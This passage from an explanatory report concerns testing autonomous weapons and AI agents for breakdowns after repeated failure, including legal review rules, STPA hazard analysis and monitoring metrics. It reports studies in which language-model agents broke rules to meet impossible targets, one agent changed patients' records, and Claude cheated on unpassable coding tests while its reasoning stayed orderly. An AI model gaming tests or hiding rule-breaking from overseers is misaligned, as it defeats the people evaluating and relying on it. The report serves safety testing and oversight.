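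When Li and colleagues later asked the same models to judge their own runs, most identified the large majority of their violations as unethical, so the violations did not come simply from a failure to recognize the rules. Difficulty does not fully explain them either. In two scenarios that asked for nearly identical statistical work, agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article and 4.5% when preparing a grant application. A tester who tried only the grant application might have concluded that the models were fairly safe.

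These agents faced a target they could not honestly meet, which resembles a search for a radar that the sensors cannot detect. But the runs were short, with at most 50 steps, and Li and colleagues did not vary how many times an agent had already failed. They also kept the conflict between target and rule in both versions of each scenario, so they did not compare these agents with ones that could have met the target honestly.

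*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to isolating repeated failure. Researchers had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and identified a pattern of internal activity for each emotion. They also gave the model coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one example, the model had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The pattern for "desperate" was weak during the first attempt and grew stronger after each failure. It peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked for the test lists but not for lists in general, and faded once the shortcut passed the tests.

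To test whether the pattern influenced the cheating, the researchers artificially strengthened it, and the model cheated more often. Strengthening the pattern for "calm" made the model cheat less. In some cases the model's written reasoning stayed orderly while it cheated, so a reader would have had no warning. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything.

This is good evidence that the internal pattern affects cheating, but the evidence that repeated failure produces the pattern is weaker. Anthropic describes the pattern rising after each failure, but does not compare this with an equally long run of successes. The pattern also appeared late in an ordinary coding session, when the model detected that it was using up its token budget, so a long session alone might trigger it. These patterns mostly reflect the text the model is currently processing, so earlier failures would probably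 matter only while the text available to the model still described them.

### How to separate failure from length

None of these studies compares a long series of failures with an equally long series of successes on the same tasks. This is the obvious control, and it should be fairly cheap with language-model agents, since Khanal and colleagues paid about half a cent per run.

A tester could give two groups of agents the same 20 tasks with the same tools. In one group, the simulation would report that every attempt had succeeded, and in the other that every attempt had failed. Both groups would then get an identical final task in which breaking a rule would help. A third group would start the final task with an empty record. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

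| What happened before the final task | Share of agents that break the rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| 20 successes | 9% |
| 20 failures | 12% |

Failure accounts for only 3 of the 10 percentage points by which the rate rises from the first group to the last. The other 7 appear in the middle group, where every attempt succeeds, so a tester who compared only the first and last groups would blame failure for the whole rise. If the tester cleared the records of some agents after 20 failures and their rate fell back to 2%, the cause would probably be the record rather than anything else the failures had changed.

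Matching the groups is hard. If only one group gets impossible tasks, the groups differ in task difficulty as well as in failure, so it is better to give both the same tasks and change only the reported result. Agents that fail also tend to keep trying, which makes their records longer. The tester could limit the number of actions in each attempt, or write the records in advance and give them to agents that had not produced them. Arike and colleagues did something similar when they had one model continue from another's record. Prewritten records can be exactly the same length, but they prevent an agent's response to one failure from helping to cause the next. A careful study would probably use both methods.

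The remedy depends on the cause. If long records cause the trouble, the operator should clear or shorten them on a schedule, even when missions are going well. If failure causes it, the system could count failures and ask for human instructions after, for example, five in a row. A safeguard that only counted failures would not detect the decline in Zhu and colleagues' agents, which got worse without failing.

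### Newer models and military systems

Newer models are clearly better at sustaining long tasks, but they do not reliably follow rules better. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the violation rate fell in five cases and rose in four. The only changes large enough to distinguish from chance were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT. Claude Opus's rate, already low at 1.3%, fell to zero.

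Newer models do not always have better memory either. When agents managed their own notes, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini had lost 76% of the stored facts by session 50, while GPT-6 Luna had lost only 9%. But in a system that repeatedly condensed its memory, Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 88% and the older Haiku 4.5 lost 30%. Upgrading to a generally better model could therefore make a particular system worse.

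The percentages from these experiments should not be applied to weapons. A search aircraft that stores its memory as a map of probabilities does not take in written accounts of its own failures, and the experiments do not show that it would copy past behavior or cheat as a language model might. For such an aircraft, they are mainly useful as examples of how to separate possible causes of anomalous behavior.

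The results are more relevant to systems like Agent Network. An agent with a daily quota of 50 confirmed targets and good evidence for only 30 would be in much the same position as the agent that changed patients' records. Whether it behaved the same way would depend on the model, its instructions, and what it could change without anyone checking.

Testing such an agent once would not be enough. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent with retained state is a different system to test from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change.

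## What weapons reviews and military test rules require

Military test rules mostly cover deliberate changes, such as a software update or a new mission. But repeated failures can also change a system's behavior, even if nobody intended a change. Anyone judging a test therefore needs to know whether any rule required a forced-failure test, in which testers make success impossible and observe the system without resetting its memory.

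Neither the main treaty on new weapons nor the two main American rules mention testing whether an autonomous system behaves anomalously when its mission keeps failing. Some of their requirements are hard to meet properly without such a test, but a test team could read the wording more loosely and run only ordinary trials.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This duty binds the more than 170 states that have joined the treaty. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, so American weapons reviews rest on national policy. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), an essay on speeding up reviews, dates that policy to 1974,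 three years before the treaty.

The article leaves the method to each state. It does not specify a test or a reviewer, or require anyone to publish the result. Lawyers have to answer questions such as whether the search aircraft can reliably tell a military radar from an airport's weather radar. If a learned component makes that distinction, the lawyers need test results, because the design documents will not answer the question.

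In the United States, the legal review, the senior officials' policy review, and test and evaluation are separate processes, but Wood and Hamilton point out that all three draw on the same evidence. A gap in the testing therefore affects both reviews. If the testers cleared the aircraft's memory before every search, the lawyers have evidence only of how it behaves with no record of earlier failures, and they may have no reason to suspect that the evidence is limited in this way.

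Whether a lawyer could insist on a forced-failure test depends partly on how likely a long run of failures is. States generally read Article 36 as covering a weapon's normal or expected use, not every conceivable misuse or malfunction. In the earlier example, if ten aircraft each fly 20 jammed searches, there is about a 73% chance that at least one fails all 20. Such a run is part of expected use against an enemy with jammers, so a lawyer has good grounds to ask for evidence. A lawyer who has seen only the 20% failure rate from the test range would put the chance of one aircraft failing all 20 searches at about 1 in 10^14, and would reasonably not ask.

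Article 36 also does not specify how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. The U.S. Department of Defense does require legal reviews of modifications as well as purchases, but someone still has to recognize that a modification has taken place. An aircraft that retrains itself after 20 jammed searches may differ more from the reviewed version than one that received a small software patch, but only the patch is documented. Lawyers could approve a stated range of learned changes and require a new review if the aircraft goes outside it, though they would need tests showing how far it can drift.

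Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense firms, so that review runs alongside development. They argue that a review that begins only when a system is ready to deploy leaves officials far behind the technology, and that any defect it uncovers forces developers to redo every version built on the faulty one. Earlier review could help with features that are hard to add late, such as a way to save, inspect and reload the aircraft's memory. However, each firm would choose when to ask for advice, and the proposal adds no extra oversight, which Wood and Hamilton count as an advantage. An adviser could therefore suggest a forced-failure test but not require one.

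### What Directive 3000.09 asks testers to show

The 2023 US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is more detailed. It requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon meets three requirements. The weapon must work as anticipated in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. It must complete engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else stop or consult an operator. It must also be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures.

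The directive does not give a number for "sufficient confidence". The standard of testing depends on the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, and the under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Until a type of weapon has such thresholds, its testers and reviewers have to decide case by case how much confidence is sufficient.

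The requirement about adaptive adversaries is the directive's best argument for a forced-failure test. An enemy whose jamming works has little reason to stop after one search, so a realistic opponent would try to keep the aircraft failing. How long is debatable, since a jammer that transmits for 40 hours also gives away its position. But the directive sets no minimum for how long the opposition must last, so a test team could also meet the requirement with an opponent who changes tactics from one trial to the next, while the team resets the aircraft each time.

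The duty to stop or consult an operator applies to one engagement at a time, which limits its usefulness here. The search aircraft can fail 20 searches without beginning an engagement, because it never finds anything to engage. It might then mistake a weather radar for a target and strike it promptly, inside its assigned area. The directive is meant to prevent unintended engagements like this one, but the duty to stop would not apply. A counter that sent the aircraft back to its operator after several failures in a row might prevent the strike. The directive neither requires nor forbids such a counter.

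Section 3 of the directive, which covers testing, also calls for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". A breakdown that appears only after many failures fits the ordinary meaning of that phrase. But a team could probably meet this requirement with a written study of how the aircraft's memory might go wrong, without flying any long runs.

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator in the loop. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and allows weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Pentagon official said in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. A test plan that relies on a person to notice the fifteenth failure should still establish that the person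 will be there.

### Which changes call for more testing

A Department of Defense directive requires that any change made to a weapon after initial operational testing be tested to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. These tests must identify any new "operating state", which the directive defines as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status. The director of operational test and evaluation can then order extra testing of each new state. Changes to the state transition matrix, a table of which states can follow which, may require another operational test of the whole system.

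Read literally, the directive could treat an aircraft's memory of 20 failures as an untested operating state, because that memory is part of the aircraft's status. This may be the directive's firmest basis for testing failure runs, but it is hard to apply. If the aircraft has five modes, such as searching and tracking, the matrix has 25 entries, and a team can check them all. But if the aircraft's map records only whether each of 300 valleys looks empty, the map has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90. The team would have to group them, perhaps by the number of failures since the last reset, and could easily choose groups that hide the problem. The requirement also covers changes made after initial testing, so it may never apply if engineers leave the software unchanged.

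The directive has a second route to more testing. Before fielding, senior officials must verify that a monitoring regime is in place to identify changes in the environment, the data inputs and the weapon's use that could contribute to failures. Afterward, the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in design or environment that call for further tests. For the search aircraft, the most natural reading of these rules is:

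| What happens | Does the directive call for more testing? |
|---|---|
| Engineers change the detection software | Yes |
| The enemy starts using a new kind of jammer | Yes, if it undermines confidence that the aircraft will avoid unintended engagements |
| The aircraft retrains its own detector in the field | Probably, if anyone notices |
| The aircraft fails 20 searches and keeps its memory | Unclear, because the jamming may count as a change but the altered memory may not |

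### Who approves a weapon and which weapons are exempt

The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Before approving fielding, they must verify that tests assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and showed that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior discovered later.

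A working group prepares the case for these officials. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the group's job was "to essentially put the paper package together". Its members include representatives of the operational test office and the department's general counsel, so the group is a good place to ask how many failures in a row the tests have covered. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the 2023 revision mainly turned a vague review into a clear procedure and added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

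Four categories of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by intercepting sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemptions for defensive weapons apply only when the targets are objects, such as missiles or drones, rather than people. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

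An exempt weapon still has to meet the testing requirements in Section 3, but it may reach troops without the three officials asking about long runs. A modern version of the Patriot battery at Dhahran could qualify for the second exemption, because its crew would supervise it and it would defend a base against missiles. Base defenses are among the weapons most likely to run for days without a restart.

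Approved weapons can avoid a second review in a similar way. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those in the original review. Because this rule covers only modified weapons, an unmodified aircraft would keep its approval even if the enemy switched from brief to sustained jamming, which is arguably a change in countermeasures. The monitoring regime would then have to catch the problem.

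### What the operational test manual adds

The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems gives operational testers more specific instructions. As a system "learns and changes its behavior" in response to its inputs, testers must characterize its emergent behavior, which the manual defines as unexpected patterns that arise from interactions among simple components and that nobody explicitly programmed. The search aircraft's corrupted map, which makes further failures more likely, could be one example, since no single component has to malfunction.

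Test plans must also account for conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits, and prioritize test cases that explore them. If a model trains during the test, the plan must state when and how often. The manual requires testers to relate any change in performance to earlier test results and to use simulation to explore failure states safely. Testers must also evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, even outside its expected performance envelope, and whether users can react to unexpected behavior in time.

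Under these requirements, a test plan that ignored runs of consecutive failures would be hard to defend for a system that has a long memory and is likely to be jammed by an enemy. They support a forced-failure test more strongly than any other American rules. However, the manual does not specify how many consecutive failures to test or when to leave a system's memory intact. A team could fly many different jammed searches, reset the system before each one, and still claim to have tested the aircraft outside its expected limits.

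The manual also requires a monitoring plan, and the program manager must set criteria for when a fielded system needs more operational testing. A reviewer could use this to insist on a specific trigger. For example, the unit could be required to save the aircraft's memory and send it to the testers after any run of failures in the field longer than the longest one tested.

This guidance is much weaker because the manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers. The Department of Defense planned to extend it once methods for testing the excluded systems had matured. For now, the manual would cover the search aircraft's detector if the detector had trained on labeled pictures of radars,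 but not a search strategy the aircraft had learned through reinforcement learning. That omission is unfortunate because a run of failures can expose flaws in the reward.

### A guidebook, and AI that only gives advice

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems covers a wider range of AI, including learned components and complex hand-written rules. It discusses systems that learn in use and describes methods for testing failure paths. However, it is guidance for test teams, and its scope notes state that it "is not a directive", so a program manager can skip a recommended method without breaking a rule, though a reviewer can still ask why. The department describes the guidebook as a snapshot of the best information available at the time and intends to update it relatively often.

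An agent that only advises commanders, like those in Agent Network, can fall outside all three documents. The directive covers only weapons, the manual excludes generative AI, and the guidebook leaves out decision aids that do not act physically. If Agent Network's agents run on language models, none of the three would require or recommend testing how they behave after 20 failed attempts to confirm a target.

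Some rules still apply to such an agent. The department has general requirements for operational testing and a separate guidebook for testing AI-enabled systems. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 also requires a standardized assessment framework for the AI models that the department uses. That framework could require tests of whole agents with their accumulated records. If it required only tests of fresh models on single questions, it would miss the effects of retained state.

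### How other countries compare

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) deals with changing systems more directly than Article 36 does. It is a set of shared norms that 58 states had endorsed when the Department of Defense published its guidebook. These states accept that military AI should be rigorously tested within well-defined uses and throughout its life. For systems that learn or update continuously, they should also make sure, for example through monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded.

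| Country | Bound by Article 36? | Endorsed the 2023 declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No, but reviews weapons as national policy | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | No |
| Russia | Yes | No |
| India | No | No |

These commitments are a poor guide to how thoroughly a country tests for long failure runs. Britain reviews weapons under a treaty obligation and the United States under national policy, but a lawyer reviewing the search aircraft in either country could receive the same file of two-hour trials, all started with the aircraft's memory empty. China and Russia have the same treaty obligation as Britain, but Article 36 does not require them to publish their reviews, so outsiders have little way of knowing what evidence their lawyers see.

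In November 2026, governments at the United Nations decided to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. They have not yet produced a requirement that testers could apply.

### What changed in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The September 3 deadline passed with no publicly known revision. Almost three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton still linked to the 2023 text and treated a revision as a proposal. In July, Tan had argued that the directive's definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul. Anyone judging a test should use the 2023 text for now, but check for a newer version before relying on a specific clause.

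The memorandum directs national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires rigorous testing. The White House defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the Pentagon adopts that definition in its test rules, testers will find it harder to justify testing only under the conditions they planned for. The memorandum also gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI and calls for a roadmap that includes an AI test range, if there is money for one.

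According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defense bill would make the directive's review process a legal requirement and specify criteria for testing. Weapons would have to record the data and logic used to choose targets. The Pentagon would also have to set up a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

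The repository could help more with this problem than the new test criteria. Nobody outside the military can tell whether no public cases are known because no fielded weapon has broken down after repeated failure or because nobody has reported it. Even a restricted collection of near misses would help testers decide how much effort the problem deserves, if each entry recorded how many missions had failed beforehand and whether anyone had cleared the system's memory.

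The bill's future is uncertain. The committee approved it 18 to 9 in June, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reported that the House version separately required updates to autonomous weapons policy. On July 14, a motion to move toward debating the Senate bill received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the November spending bill, still refers to the measure by its bill number, which suggests it had not become law by then.

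The office that would have to enforce many of these rules may shrink. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the operational test office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Under the directive, the office sets standards for collecting data after fielding and decides which new operating states need testing. The Senate committee would also make it responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. A forced-failure test takes many hours and no rule explicitly requires it, so an office short of staff and money could easily drop it.

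Responsibility for buying these weapons is changing too. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. Hegseth also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The memo also requires officials to discuss the command's proposed acquisition powers with Congress by the end of December 2026.

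If the new command does buy its own weapons, someone will have to make it responsible for testing them. Directive 3000.09 applies to every combatant command, but the Department of Defense assigns testing to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies. The directive predates the new command and does not make it responsible for testing.

### Faster fielding or stricter tests

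The case for speed is strongest where the enemy changes quickly. In Ukraine, forces have adapted drones and electronic warfare within days. Wood and Hamilton note that testing a learned system can take longer than building its next version. Delay can also leave troops using a model trained on outdated jammers. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a new policy could be out of date within six months.

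The Pentagon has pressed this argument hardest for counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force who rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a fast-moving threat. In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of guidance meant to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A base with no defense against drones is in danger every day that it waits for one, and that risk may be far greater than the risk of a rare software fault.

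Long failure runs make the conflict between speed and testing worse. Suppose engineers update the search aircraft's software every two weeks, and the test plan calls for ten failure runs of 40 hours each. That is 400 hours of flying, but two weeks contain only 336, so a single aircraft could not finish testing one version before the next arrived. Three aircraft could finish in under a week of continuous flying, and simulation might be faster still. The testers could also reuse earlier results if they showed that an update did not affect the memory or anything that reads it.

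Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned in a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump's order that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that countries hosting American forces might respond by restricting their access. Gallego also argued that this gives adversaries a reason to provoke such incidents by manipulating weapons that the United States has fielded hastily.

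The argument about manipulation applies especially to runs of failures, because the enemy may control how long they last. If an enemy learned that the search aircraft starts reporting weather radars after fifteen empty searches, it could jam the aircraft until fifteen searches had failed, and so trigger a fault that would almost never appear by chance. Testers therefore have good reason not to dismiss a long run just because they calculate that it is improbable.

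Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, was less worried about the update and told NOTUS that the military would put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have little use for a weapon they cannot trust. But that incentive works best on faults that show up in ordinary trials or early use, because commanders cannot reject a weapon over a fault nobody has seen.

Wood and Hamilton want faster reviews, but they warn against cutting rules carelessly, because many that look unnecessary were written after accidents, some of them deadly. If a program cannot wait for full testing, officials could approve the system for more limited use. For example, if testers have had time to try only five failures in a row, officials could approve the search aircraft for runs of up to five failures and require it to return to its operator for instructions or a reset after that. The aircraft would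 reach troops sooner, and the testers could raise the limit as they completed longer runs.

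## Deciding what counts as a breakdown and detecting it

"The system must not behave anomalously after repeated failure" is a reasonable aim but untestable as written, because it does not specify which behavior is anomalous, how many failures count as repeated, or what to measure. If the search aircraft abandoned half its valleys after ten failed searches, one tester might call that a breakdown and another a sensible change of plan.

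A test team needs to settle these questions before the aircraft flies. If it waits until afterward, it will choose the standard already knowing the result, and a program that is late and over budget has strong reasons to choose a lenient one.

### Finding the hazards with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how a system could cause harm, including when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps.

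The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as the death of a civilian, the loss of the aircraft or the failure of the mission. It then lists the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. For the search aircraft, these might be flying outside its assigned area, attacking something other than a military radar, or having too little fuel to get home. Leveson and Thomas advise against using words such as "unsafe" or "unintended" in a hazard, because they do not specify the condition to prevent. "Anomalous" has the same flaw. The team then inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the aircraft must stay inside its assigned area". It can also add constraints for when prevention fails, such as "if the aircraft leaves its assigned area, it must detect this, hold its fire and return".

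Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The operator gives the mission software an area and a set of rules, and the software steers the aircraft and points its sensors. Each controller, human or machine, bases its decisions on a picture of the world called its process model. The search aircraft's process model includes its map and sensor weights, so it contains much of the aircraft's retained state.

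Drawing the diagram can expose missing feedback. If the operator's screen shows the aircraft's position but not how many searches have failed, the operator may not know that anything is wrong. In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas (2024) found a similar gap in the XQ-58A, a large American uncrewed aircraft first flown by learned software in July 2023. The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the software was doing, and "autonomy mode" did not always mean that the software was in control.

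In the third step, the team takes each action a controller can order and considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. For the order to continue searching, they might be:

| How the order could cause harm | Example after a run of failures |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | The aircraft gives up after one empty search, and the mission fails |
| The software gives it | The aircraft starts an eleventh search with a corrupted map |
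| The timing or sequence is wrong | The aircraft starts the next search before checking its position against the boundary |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The aircraft keeps searching until it cannot get home |

Finally, the team works out why any of these things would happen. Bowers and Thomas give a teaching example of an uncrewed aircraft that aborts a landing without enough fuel to abort safely. The aircraft infers the crosswind at the landing site from how much it is slipping sideways at altitude, and it aborts at once if the figure is too high. The operator has heard that the wind on the ground is fine and requests another landing, which the aircraft aborts for the same reason. Each attempt uses more of the remaining fuel, even though no component has failed.

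For the search aircraft, a similar explanation might be that fifteen jammed searches have lowered its detection threshold so far that it reports a weather radar as a target. The team can test this by jamming fifteen searches, leaving the memory intact, and putting a civilian weather radar in view during the sixteenth.

The Department of Defense reports that experts applied STPA to a neural network-controlled aircraft after the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes and found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. The result is impressive, but without a comparison to other methods, it is unclear how much of it is due to STPA. Experts who spent the same number of days on a different method might also have found many problems.

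STPA does not estimate how likely a hazard is, and its results depend heavily on who takes part. It is also hard to know when the list of explanations is complete. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to build these explanations, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. For this problem, the most likely gap is the effect of earlier failures, because none of the four categories prompts a team to consider it. The team should therefore ask whether each action would still be safe after the twentieth failure.

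### Three kinds of criteria

STPA identifies what needs a limit, but the team still has to choose the numbers. For the search aircraft, with invented figures, the criteria might be:

| Kind of criterion | Example | How testers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on area | The aircraft never leaves its assigned area | Range instruments track its position |
| Hard limit on target class | It never attacks anything except a military radar | Testers place known objects on the range and simulate weapon releases |
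| Hard limit on authorization | It never attacks after its authorization has expired | Testers let the authorization expire during a search |
| Required response | After five failed searches in a row, it stops and asks for instructions within one minute, and returns if it gets no reply within ten | Testers count the failures themselves |
| Permitted drift | In a fixed set of recorded scenes, it mistakes at most one more civilian radar in 100 for a target than it did before the run | Testers replay the scenes before and after |

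One violation of a hard limit fails the run, even if the aircraft finds a radar. Testers should measure the aircraft's position independently, because an aircraft with a navigation error may cross the boundary while its own records show it inside.

Testers also need limits they can adjust. On the XQ-58A, an automatic mechanism disabled the learned software if the aircraft went outside set limits on altitude and airspeed. Bowers and Thomas found that testers could not easily change those limits, so they could not test the mechanism without flying the aircraft to the real ones. With an adjustable limit, a team could set a test boundary ten kilometers inside the edge of the range and see whether the search aircraft crosses it.

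Some hard limits have to cover a series of actions. Another mechanism on the XQ-58A capped the size of each command from the software but kept no record of earlier commands. The software could therefore have made the aircraft oscillate more and more widely without exceeding the cap. Similarly, it might be acceptable for the search aircraft to make one low pass over a village but not twenty.

The required response goes further than the legal duty to stop or seek input, which covers only engagements. This requirement is easy to write badly. If reporting a radar reset the aircraft's count of failures, an aircraft that mistook a weather radar for a target would return its count to zero, and the breakdown would disable the safeguard. Only a find that an operator has confirmed should reset the count. The team must also decide whether restarting the software should reset it, and what the aircraft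 should do if the enemy is also jamming its radio.

Limits on drift are the hardest to set. It is better to base them on the consequences of drift than on how much the aircraft's behavior normally varies, because unusual behavior might be harmless or even an improvement. If the aircraft will pass 1,000 civilian radars during a campaign, one more mistake per 100 radars means ten more mistakes. Operators could probably handle ten more false reports from an unarmed aircraft, but ten more attacks by an armed one would be intolerable, so the armed aircraft's permitted drift on civilian radars should be close to zero.

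### When nobody knows the right answer

A test oracle is the rule or procedure a tester uses to decide whether an observed behavior was acceptable. For a hard limit, it can be as simple as a line on a map that the system must not cross. But designers give a system autonomy partly because they cannot list the right action for every situation, and in the situations they cannot list, the tester has no correct answer to compare the behavior against. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem.

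Richard and colleagues argue that the problem is especially serious when a system can change its own priorities. In their example, an agent reorders priorities across several levels of command as a campaign develops. It might do so because new intelligence justifies the change or because it has misread what the commander wants, and its output could be identical in both cases. A change at one level also alters the tasks of the units below, so the same uncertainty extends to those tasks.

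The search aircraft might likewise abandon its northern valleys after ten failures and start patrolling a road. Its flight path would be the same whether new intelligence showed that the radars were moving by road, or its software was in effect geared toward avoiding empty searches rather than finding radars and the road offered more objects to report.

The argument holds for a single observation, but testers can also create a situation in which the two explanations predict different actions, for example by giving the aircraft strong evidence of a radar in a northern valley. An aircraft that is trying to find radars should go back, while one that is avoiding empty searches may stay on the road. Testers can also repeat the run without the intelligence that supposedly justified the change. If the aircraft moves to the road anyway, something else caused the move. A few checks like these cannot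 rule out every misread objective, because some would affect the aircraft's behavior only in situations that nobody has tested.

Testers can also use partial oracles, which reject some bad behavior without fully defining good behavior. One example is a rule about the order of events, such as "the aircraft never reports a radar before a second sensor has checked it", which applies whatever route the aircraft takes. Another is a paired comparison, in which the aircraft flies the same search once with its memory of ten failures and once without. Testers should be able to explain any difference between the two flights, even though it may not be a fault.

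The team needs human judgment for the rest. Before the test, experts could write down which responses they would accept, then judge recordings without knowing whether the aircraft found a radar. If they disagree about the same flight, the requirement is probably unclear, and more flights will not resolve the disagreement.

### What internal logs add

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends "cognitive instrumentation", or recording a system's internal state and how it reaches its decisions. On the search aircraft, this would include the map, the sensor weights, the detection threshold and the score of each option the software considered. A tester could then see whether the aircraft moved to the road because a new report raised the road's score or because jammed searches had lowered the valleys' scores.

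Sparrow and colleagues show why this matters with the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Early reports suggested that the car had detected the pedestrian but taken no evasive action. They list several possible reasons, writing before the investigation had finished:

- The software mistook the pedestrian for a harmless object, such as a plastic bag.
- It misjudged where the pedestrian was.
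- It wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time.
- It recognized the danger but left the response to the human driver, because it raised so many false alarms.

Each of these would need a different repair, but from outside the car they would look much the same.

Logs are harder to use than this suggests. A machine's internal picture of the world may be nothing like a person's, so testers may struggle to compare it with the truth. Sparrow and colleagues also distinguish an incorrect picture from an incomplete one. The aircraft's records might accurately list every pass over every valley but omit whether the enemy was jamming the sensor at the time. A tester checking them against the truth would find no errors, even though the software lacked the most important fact.

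Richard and colleagues point out that a log shows which stored items were involved in a decision but not which of them changed it. To find the cause, testers can save the aircraft's memory after fifteen failures, load copies into a simulator, and alter one part at a time. If the false report disappears when they restore the original sensor weights, but not when they restore the original map, the weights are the likely cause. However, a replay cannot reproduce a signal that the recorder missed.

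Recording also has drawbacks. At one megabyte per second, a 40-hour run would produce 144 gigabytes. The Department of Defense warns of data overload, added complexity and the expense of building the recording tools. It also notes that logs may not make a learned component understandable. The recorder must not disturb the system, as American commanders feared it would with Patriot.

### Comparing early and late behavior

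Even without an oracle, testers can detect changes in a system's behavior during a run. The Department of Defense requires operational testers to enable timely detection of data drift, meaning a change in a system's inputs. Jamming changes those inputs by design and would set off a data drift alarm in every jammed run, so testers also need to monitor what the system does.

One method is to compare how often the aircraft takes each kind of action at the beginning and end of a run. Suppose the figures are:

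| Action | Searches 1 to 5 | Searches 16 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the search pattern | 60% | 40% |
| Inspect an object | 25% | 25% |
| Report a radar | 10% | 30% |
| Ask for instructions | 5% | 5% |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence reduces the difference to a single number. If pᵢ is the early share of action i, qᵢ is the late share, and mᵢ is the average of the two, the divergence is:

D = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

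This measure is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two periods have no actions in common. Here it is 0.052, and the significance of that value depends on how many actions the testers recorded. With 20 independent actions in each period, the measure would average about 0.05 even if nothing had changed. With 200 in each, it would average about 0.005, so 0.052 would be strong evidence of a change. Real actions are rarely independent, so a team should find the normal range from runs in which the system behaved acceptably.

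Richard and colleagues describe MI9, a monitoring framework for AI agents that applies this measure to their tool calls and other events. The measure is more informative than the meltdown onset point, which would not change if the agent swapped one tool for another.

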